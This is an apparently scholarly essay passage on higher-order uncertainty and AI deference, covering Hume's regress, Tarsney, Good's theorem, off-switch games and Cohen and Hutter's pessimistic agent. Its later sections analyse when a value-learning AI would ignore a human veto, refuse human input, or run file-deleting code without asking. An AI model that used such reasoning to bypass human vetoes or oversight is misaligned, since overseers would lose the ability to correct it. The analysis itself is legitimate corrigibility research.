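The worry about confidence comes from David Hume's *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume began with arithmetic. The rules of addition are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so even a careful sum is only probably right. How probable depends on how often the person has been wrong before. But people's estimates of their own reliability come from the same fallible minds, so those estimates need correcting too, and so do the corrections. Hume thought that each correction had to weaken the original belief, even if it came out in the person's favour. He concluded that, since no finite quantity can survive endless reductions, the result would be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

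If each check left a belief with 95 percent of its strength, 14 checks would leave it with less than half, and 100 checks would leave 0.6 percent.

Hume didn't think anyone loses their beliefs this way. After one or two rounds the reasoning becomes strained, and further doubts have little effect on what people feel. Hume took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than reasoning. That explanation wouldn't reassure the designer of a machine that could follow the argument through a thousand rounds without strain.

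The argument has a mathematical gap, because endless reductions needn't add up to a total loss. If the first check removes 5 percent of a belief's strength, the second 2.5 percent, and each later check half as much as the last, the belief keeps about 90 percent of its strength no matter how many checks follow.

The standard reply goes further: doubt about an estimate needn't lower it at all, because the estimate could be too low as well as too high. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that a statement is true, but on 5 percent of such occasions your judgement is no better than a coin toss. Your confidence should fall to

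0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 96.55 percent

Now suppose you doubt the 5 percent figure and think the true error rate is equally likely to be 2 or 8 percent. Your confidence would be 98.02 percent in one case and 95.08 percent in the other, and the average is still 96.55 percent. Hume was right that the first doubt should lower your confidence, but the next one should lower it further only if you have reason to think you underestimated your error rate.

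Probabilities can't all fall to zero, since the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 1. In a 1981 paper, Keith Lehrer criticised Hume's argument and defended giving probabilities to probabilities. Lehrer pointed out that different methods, such as trusting the experts and reasoning for oneself, can produce conflicting probabilities for the same theory, and that we can then ask how probable each of those is.

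### One number for one bet

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, explained why second-order probabilities are tempting. Someone might believe that all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also that getting four or five heads is more likely than getting heads on the first two tosses. These beliefs conflict, because under the first one the probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32. Probability theory doesn't determine which belief to give up. People would normally keep the one they felt surer of, and a probability about a probability looks like a way to express how sure they are.

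Savage thought second-order probabilities faced insurmountable difficulties. If you are unsure whether an event's probability is 40 or 60 percent, you can average the two into a single "composite" probability, which plays the role the second-order probability was supposed to take over. Savage also thought that anyone who accepted second-order probabilities would have to accept an endless hierarchy of them, which would be very hard to interpret and would still average out to one number. Arbital used the same averaging to argue that doubt an AI can't resolve amounts to a fixed goal.

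A paper from 1987, *Higher Order Probabilities*, shows that ordinary probabilities can always replace the higher-order ones, provided they cover combinations of events. The proviso matters because a single number for a single event leaves out how fast someone will learn. Here are three people who would all accept the same bets on the first toss of a coin:

| Belief about the coin | Heads on the first toss | Ten heads in a row | Heads on the eleventh toss, after ten heads |
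|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Every bias is equally likely | 50% | 9% | 92% |
| It always lands heads or always lands tails | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last row is Savage's example of someone who is sure that the chance of heads is one half without thinking the coin is fair. For the person in the middle row, the chance of another head after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten heads in a row. Similarly, two value learners could agree about how good an act is and still respond very differently to ten objections. Second-order uncertainty therefore does not affect a single choice the learner must make before it gets more evidence, but it can greatly affect later choices.

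### Where further levels stop mattering

The statistician I. J. Good used hierarchies of probabilities for decades and wasn't troubled that they had no natural end. He accepted that probabilities become vaguer at higher levels, but found that they usually matter less there, and he stopped adding levels when another would make little difference.

The coin shows why this often works. Suppose you can't decide between two priors. One treats every bias as equally likely. The other adds the equivalent of nine heads and nine tails to the first, so it expects a nearly fair coin. You could give each prior a weight, and if you couldn't decide whether the first should get 25 or 50 percent, you could weight those two figures as well. The table shows how much a change at each level affects your forecast for the next toss after ten heads.

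| What changes | Chance of heads before the change | Chance of heads after the change |
|---|---|---|
| You switch from the nearly fair prior to the even one | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| The weight on the even prior rises from 25 to 50 percent | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| The weight on that 50 percent figure rises from 25 to 50 percent | 89.2% | 89.7% |

Stopping after the second or third level would lose very little. But every level in the table assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and each toss is independent. If the tosses came from a machine that produced ten heads and then ten tails, the next toss would certainly be tails, but more levels of this kind would still leave the forecast near 90 percent heads.

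### Rules for choosing between rules

An agent also needs a rule for acting on its probabilities, and it can doubt that rule too. Philosophers have studied this mainly as a problem about moral uncertainty. Suppose you give a 60 percent probability to a moral theory that permits eating meat and 40 percent to one that condemns it. A meat dinner is worth +1 under the first theory and −10 under the second. If you follow the more probable theory, you eat the meat. If you maximise expected value, you don't, because the expected value of eating it is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. You may not know which of these rules is right, and any rule for choosing between them would be open to doubt as well. Andrew Sepielli calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in *Should you look before you leap*, in The Philosophers' Magazine.

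In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney (2019) uses this problem to argue against the view that a rule applies to you only if you accept it. Suppose that view is true, and that you can't act on a rule you doubt unless a higher rule specifies how to allow for the doubt. A reasonable person has some doubt at every level, so they could never rationally do anything. Since people can sometimes act rationally, Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they believe it.

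For Tarsney, this is the principle that your choices should fit your beliefs about what you have most reason to do. Tarsney provisionally interprets this as maximising expected value. The principle takes account of your doubts about morality but ignores your doubts about rationality, so the regress stops after one step. Tarsney argues that it matters whether you do what you have most reason to do, whereas being rational matters only because it generally helps you do that. You may therefore eat the meat only if no alternative has a higher expected value, even if you are convinced by good arguments against maximising expected value.

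That last consequence is hard to accept, and Tarsney admits the view has a drawback, since the rules of rationality "cannot help us navigate our uncertainties about rationality itself". But Tarsney argues that every theory has this drawback, because whatever rationality turns out to be, there will be some standard that people can fail to meet while sincerely rejecting it.

The regress can also return when moral theories measure value in different units. Expected value makes sense only if you can compare +1 under one theory with −10 under another. If each unit of the stricter theory were worth a tenth as much, the meat dinner would have an expected value of +0.2, and you should eat it. You could be unsure about the exchange rate and about how to handle that uncertainty. One reply is that this is uncertainty about how strong the stricter theory's reasons are, so the principle already covers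 it. For example, if the two exchange rates were equally likely, the dinner would have an expected value of −1.6.

### When the levels converge

Another solution is to show that the disagreement shrinks at each level. Tarsney considers a result by the economist Philip Trammell the most promising attempt. Suppose an agent considers only finitely many rules at each level, and each rule gives every option a number on a common scale. Suppose also that when the rules one level down disagree about an option, each rule's number for it lies strictly between their highest and lowest values. Trammell proved that the values then converge. In general this can take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of levels, but an ordinary sequence is enough if the rules also respond smoothly to small changes and the same rule is correct at every level.

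The act worth +10 if it is good and −50 if it is bad provides an example. With the rival hypothesis W included, its expected value before anyone objected was +0.6. Suppose the learner is unsure whether to use that average or a cautious rule that takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case. It gives each rule a probability of one half and uses both again to settle the disagreement between them:

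| Level | Average | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | −24.7 |
| 2 | −12.1 | −18.4 |
| 3 | −15.2 | −16.8 |
| 4 | −16.0 | −16.4 |
| Limit | −16.3 | −16.3 |

The learner never becomes certain which rule is right, and the values in the two columns never become exactly equal at any finite level. But both values are negative from the second level on, so the learner can stop there and decide against the act.

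Trammell's conditions are demanding. Tarsney points out that following the most probable theory means adopting that theory's answer rather than compromising, and that many moral theories don't assign numbers to options.

A rule that considers only the worst case also breaks the conditions, even with very little support. Suppose the learner gives the average 99 percent and the worst-case rule 1 percent at every level. The act's value under the average falls from +0.6 to +0.1 and then to −0.4. After about 70 levels it is −25, and it keeps falling towards −50. This is much like what Hume feared, because every level removes 1 percent of what is left above −50. If the learner also takes seriously a rule that considers only the best case, its range of answers stays at −50 to +10 at every level.

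### Paying to learn which rule is right

An agent that doubts its rule might try to find out which rule is correct. In *The Value of Normative Information* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (not Stuart Russell) found that this is less straightforward than it seems. The paper describes Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or give it up for a coin toss that might win her a mug worth 96. Expected utility theory values the toss at 48, while a risk-averse theory that squares the probability of winning values it at 24. Rita gives each theory a probability of one half, and an oracle offers to tell her which is correct before she chooses.

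| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then choose | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Asking is free, but both theories rank it below tossing the coin, because each counts the cases in which the oracle would name the other theory and Rita would act on it. J. S. Russell proposes using each theory's valuation only for the cases in which that theory is correct. Asking is then worth 48 if expected utility theory is correct and 32 if the risk-averse theory is, for an average of 40, which makes it Rita's best option. J. S. Russell proved that, under some technical assumptions, an agent always values being told the correct theory if and only if it combines the theories in this way.

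But an agent that does this, and thinks that risk aversion might be rational, must sometimes turn down free information about ordinary facts. In another example, Rico can keep 23 or take a gamble that also pays 23 if expected utility theory is correct. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the gamble pays 32 when a first coin lands tails, and either 96 or 0, depending on a second coin, when the first lands heads. Under the risk-averse theory, the gamble is worth 22, so Rico should decline it. But if he saw the first coin, the gamble would then be worth 24 or 32 under that theory, and he should accept it either way. Under the risk-averse theory, Rico therefore does best to decline without looking at the coin. J. S. Russell finds the conflict puzzling and doesn't decide which kind of information an agent should stop valuing.

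J. S. Russell also denies that doubt about how to combine theories requires a higher-level rule. On this view, some way of combining them is correct and determines what the agent should do, whether or not the agent knows it. This ends the regress in the same way as Tarsney's principle, but the agent may never find out what it should have done.

### An unexamined top level

Convergence answers the complaint that a hierarchy never yields a decision, at least for agents that meet Trammell's conditions. It also helps with the complaint about confidence, because the values settle on something definite. But it doesn't show that the result is right, since the values can converge equally well on very different results. When the learner above gave the cautious rule a probability of 50 percent, the act's value settled at −16.3. With 10 percent it would settle at −4.0. With 1 percent it would settle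 at +0.1, and the learner would go ahead. Demski's recursive quantilizers had a similar weakness, since a distribution that another step leaves unchanged can still be a crazy one.

The complaint that matters for a learner whose top level may be wrong is therefore the one about leaving that level unexamined. Suppose someone objects to an act that initially seemed equally likely to be good or bad, worth +20 if good and −10 if bad. The learner should stop if the act is now more than 67 percent likely to be bad. In the earlier example of sensible, contrary and indifferent people, an objection made an act 78 percent likely to be bad under one view of how common each kind is, and 50 percent under another. If the learner gives the two views equal weight, the act is 64 percent likely to be bad, and the learner goes ahead. If it gives the first view 70 percent of the weight, the probability rises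 to just under 70 percent, and it stops.

Observing behaviour cannot correct that weight, because both views predict the same behaviour. The learner can doubt the weight, and doubt that doubt, but the doubts always combine into a single weight that determines whether it listens.

The philosophical answers are of little help to a designer. Even if Tarsney is right that the correct principle applies to people whether or not they believe it, a machine acts on whatever rule its designers gave it. Robinson (2025) argues in *The AI-design regress* that designers face their own regress, and that existing strategies for deciding where to stop are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

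A learner with two levels of doubt can be as wrong as one with two hundred, so the danger depends much more on what the levels contain than on how many there are. Suppose someone who thought every bias of the coin equally likely had also given a 1 percent probability to the machine that produces ten heads and then ten tails. After ten heads, that probability would be 10 percent. One tail would raise it to 57 percent, and a second to 90 percent. Adding more doubts about the coin's bias, however many, could not have had this effect.

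## Does a learner that doubts its own updating still gain from listening?

Robbie waits for Harriet's verdict on a hotel because her answer is informative. But a robot that doubts its own reasoning may also doubt whether it would interpret her answer correctly, so the self-doubt that is supposed to keep it listening could give it a reason not to listen.

### Good's theorem

The case for waiting comes from a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent has to choose one act and can first find out, for free, which of several events is true. Good showed that

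sum over events of: P(event) × value of the best act given that event ≥ value of the best act now

The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the agent learns. Suppose horses A and B are equally likely to win a race, and a bet on either one wins 1 or loses 2. Each bet is worth −0.5, so you shouldn't bet. But if A is 75 percent likely to win in the rain and B is 75 percent likely to win in the sun, an accurate weather forecast lets you make a bet worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25.

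"Free" means that the information changes nothing except the agent's beliefs. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, stresses that the agent must be certain of this, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that always updates correctly but isn't sure that it will.

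### Refusing a free look

In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on a coin of unknown bias and can watch one toss before betting on the next. If the first toss lands heads, she should give the next a two-thirds chance of heads. A modest bet wins or loses 1, and a reckless bet wins 2 or loses 10. Without watching, Ann's best expected payoff is 0. After she sees heads, the modest bet on heads has an expected payoff of 1/3 and the reckless one has an expected payoff of −2.

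Ann worries that she might overreact and become 95 percent sure of another head. The reckless bet would then look like the best one, and she would take it. (Neth has her become 90 percent sure, but at that figure the two bets tie.) If the probability of overreacting is ε, then

value of watching = (1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2

This is negative once ε exceeds 1/7 (about 14 percent), so Ann should then refuse to watch, even if she would have reacted correctly.

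Neth proved that if an agent has any doubt about its updating, there is some possible choice for which it should refuse free information, and that such doubt never makes information more valuable. Both proofs rely on the assumption that the agent's lapses are unrelated to which act is best, and neither shows that refusals would be common. If Ann put her chance of overreacting at 10 percent, watching would still be worth 0.1. A little self-doubt matters only when the information was worth little to begin with or a lapse would do great harm.

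A capable AI system would have grounds to doubt its own updating. Neth points out that it could only approximate Bayes' rule and that, as a physical object, it could malfunction. An advanced system would presumably know both. Cromwell's rule also supports such doubt, because a learner that gave no probability to updating badly could never learn that it had.

### Listening and deferring

The argument so far is against listening and then deciding. In the off-switch game, Harriet's veto takes effect however Robbie interprets it, so Robbie's self-doubt counts differently. When Robbie's belief about the hotel's value ranged from −10 to 90, booking outright was worth 40 and a binding veto from a reliable Harriet was worth 40.5. If Robbie instead heard her answer and decided for itself, but mistook yes for no and no for yes with probability ε, listening would be worth only 40.5 − 41ε. A robot that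 distrusts its own reading of her answer therefore does better to let the answer bind it.

A binding veto doesn't protect Robbie from Harriet's mistakes, though. If she gives the wrong answer with probability δ, then

value of asking = 0.9 × (1 − δ) × 45 − 0.1 × δ × 5 = 40.5 − 41δ

The first term comes from good hotels she approves, and the second from bad ones she approves by mistake. The total falls to 40, the value of booking outright, at the 1.2 percent error rate that Neth found.

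Good's theorem still holds here. At an error rate of 2 percent, asking is worth 39.7 if Robbie must follow her answer, so it does better to book outright. If Robbie could hear her answer and then choose, listening would be worth exactly 40, the same as booking outright, because Robbie would book even after a no. Her no would be fairly likely to be a mistake, so the hotel would still be worth 2.8 on average. Robbie would have no reason to avoid her opinion but also no reason to act on it, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

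An error rate above 1.2 percent is plausible. Neth mentions noisy microphones, lies and self-deception. Benavoli and colleagues add people who have to choose between options they can't compare. Such people may answer differently each time, which looks like error to a robot that assumes they have a complete ranking. Designers could try to make Robbie ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but a system with such an unrealistic view of people would do badly at many of the tasks they want it for.

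### Agents that dislike risk or vague odds

Good's theorem also fails for some agents that don't maximise expected utility. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, showed that gathering more evidence isn't always rational when the risk of being misled outweighs the likely gain. J. S. Russell's Rico, who declined a free look at a coin, had to consider a theory that permits this kind of risk avoidance. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if such risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having good beliefs.

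Risk aversion can also make a robot defer more. Suppose Robbie squares the probability of doing better than any given amount, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. Booking the hotel outright is then worth 23.3, and asking a reliable Harriet is worth 24.3. The gain from asking is almost twice what it was, because her veto removes the outcomes that a risk-averse robot gives the most extra weight. Harriet can err about 2 percent of the time before asking becomes the worse choice. Risk aversion therefore removes the guarantee that an agent will welcome information, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent less willing to accept a veto.

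Vague probabilities cause a different problem. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, examine a conflict between the attractive ideas that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence and that a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs. The earlier example of sensible and contrary people shows how the conflict arises. Sensible people object to 90 percent of bad acts and 10 percent of good ones, and contrary people do the reverse. Suppose a learner believes only that between 10 and 90 percent of people are sensible. It is considering an act that is equally likely to be good or bad, worth +20 if good and −10 if bad.

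Before the learner hears from anyone, it values the act at +5. Whether or not someone then objects, the probability that the act is bad could be anywhere from 18 to 82 percent. A learner that goes by the worst case, 82 percent, will value the act at −4.6 either way and do nothing. It expects to lose an act worth +5 by listening, so it would give up some value to avoid hearing from people. It could avoid the loss by committing in advance to act regardless, but then asking would be pointless.

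### A pessimist with a mentor

Worst-case reasoning can also lead an agent to ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that earns rewards in an unfamiliar world and can hand any decision to a mentor. The agent collects its models of the world, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95 percent. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

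To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate for its own plans by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero. The agent therefore holds its own plans to a stricter standard than the mentor's, since it judges its own by the worst plausible model and the mentor's by a randomly drawn one.

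Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that a sufficiently pessimistic one probably never causes an event that has never happened before. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, so this could cover turning the sky orange, or the first time the agent disables its off switch. The proof uses a "trap" model that agrees with the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If the agent keeps a share s of its belief, then

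chance that the agent causes the event ≤ (1 − s) / (prior probability of the trap model)

Until the event happens, the trap model predicts everything as well as the truth does, so routine evidence can't count against it. The rival to M was durable for the same reason, since it matched all of M's predictions about everyday behaviour. But the bound can require extreme pessimism. If the trap model has a prior of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires an s of 99.999999 percent.

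The guarantee requires that the true model of the world and the mentor's actual way of choosing both be among the agent's hypotheses, that the rewards the agent observes stay above some positive minimum, and that the mentor not cause the catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter note that considering all computable models would make the condition on the world mild, but the calculations would then be intractable. Their agent also observes its rewards directly, whereas a value learner has to infer what is good from what people do, so a wrong model of people could distort every reward it infers.

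Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, classify the performance guarantee as one that measures an agent's performance only from the situations it has reached. An agent that has already ruined everything can meet such a guarantee by doing as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare their agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and never makes the agent's mistakes. Their agent asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen, and they proved that its average shortfall per step relative to the mentor shrinks to zero even when some errors are permanent.

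This agent can ask without estimating how often its conclusions are wrong, but it needs a sound measure of which situations are alike, because it assumes that what it learned in one carries over to similar ones. An eleventh day at the same freezer would have seemed familiar to the first ice cream learner. In both designs, the agent also asks less often as it learns. Most designers want this from a helper, but it means neither proof guarantees lasting deference.

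### When the learner knows something the person doesn't

A learner can have a reason not to defer even if it trusts both itself and the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant with code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

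| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, which is worth 1.75. Running legacy code without asking risks a loss of only 1, and the user can now infer from a question that the code is modern.

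Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. In this example, telling the user the type of code would raise the value to 2. But giving the user more information, without giving them all of it, can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code. The extra knowledge makes a better joint plan possible, which happens to involve less asking.

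These results assume a single round, free answers, a rational user and a shared goal, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. In the example, acting without asking is good for the user. But a value learner can mistake its false beliefs for private information. The ice cream learner would treat your ten scoops of vanilla as something it knew about you that your request for chocolate didn't reflect. If it told you about them, you could reply that the freezer held nothing else, but this would help only if the learner's model of people let it believe you.

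### Which judgement the doubt discredits

How doubt affects deference depends on whose judgement is in doubt. In the earlier hotel example, Robbie thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. If Harriet errs 1 percent of the time, asking her is barely worthwhile. Each row below gives a 5 percent probability to a different way Robbie could be mistaken, and Harriet's veto is binding in every row.

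| What Robbie suspects | Gain from asking instead of booking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.09 |
| The hotel's value really runs from −40 to 60 | +0.47 |
| Harriet's answers are coin tosses | −0.91 |
| The value runs from −40 to 60 and her answers are coin tosses | −0.16 |

Robbie is more inclined to ask when it doubts its own opinion of the hotel, but it books without asking if it doubts Harriet. In the last row, the important one for second-order uncertainty, Robbie accepts that it may be badly wrong about the hotel. But the same doubt makes it distrust the answer that could have corrected it, so it books anyway.

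The rival hypothesis W, the outside view and Yudkowsky's self-applying belief can keep a learner deferring only if its doubt is like that in the second row, which lowers its trust in its own judgement but not in people's. Cohen and Hutter built the same imbalance into their agent's rule for asking.

Doubting its whole inference procedure doesn't give a learner a reason to trust people's objections over its own conclusions. Its belief that those objections indicate real mistakes comes from its model of humans, which is part of that procedure, so it has to doubt that belief too. Designers have to add trust in people separately, as a normative assumption, or make the learner obey regardless of what it believes.

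A learner that trusts neither itself nor people may still be cautious. If an act seems equally likely to be worth +10 or −50, its expected value is −20, and the learner does nothing. But it would also do nothing if people urged it to go ahead.
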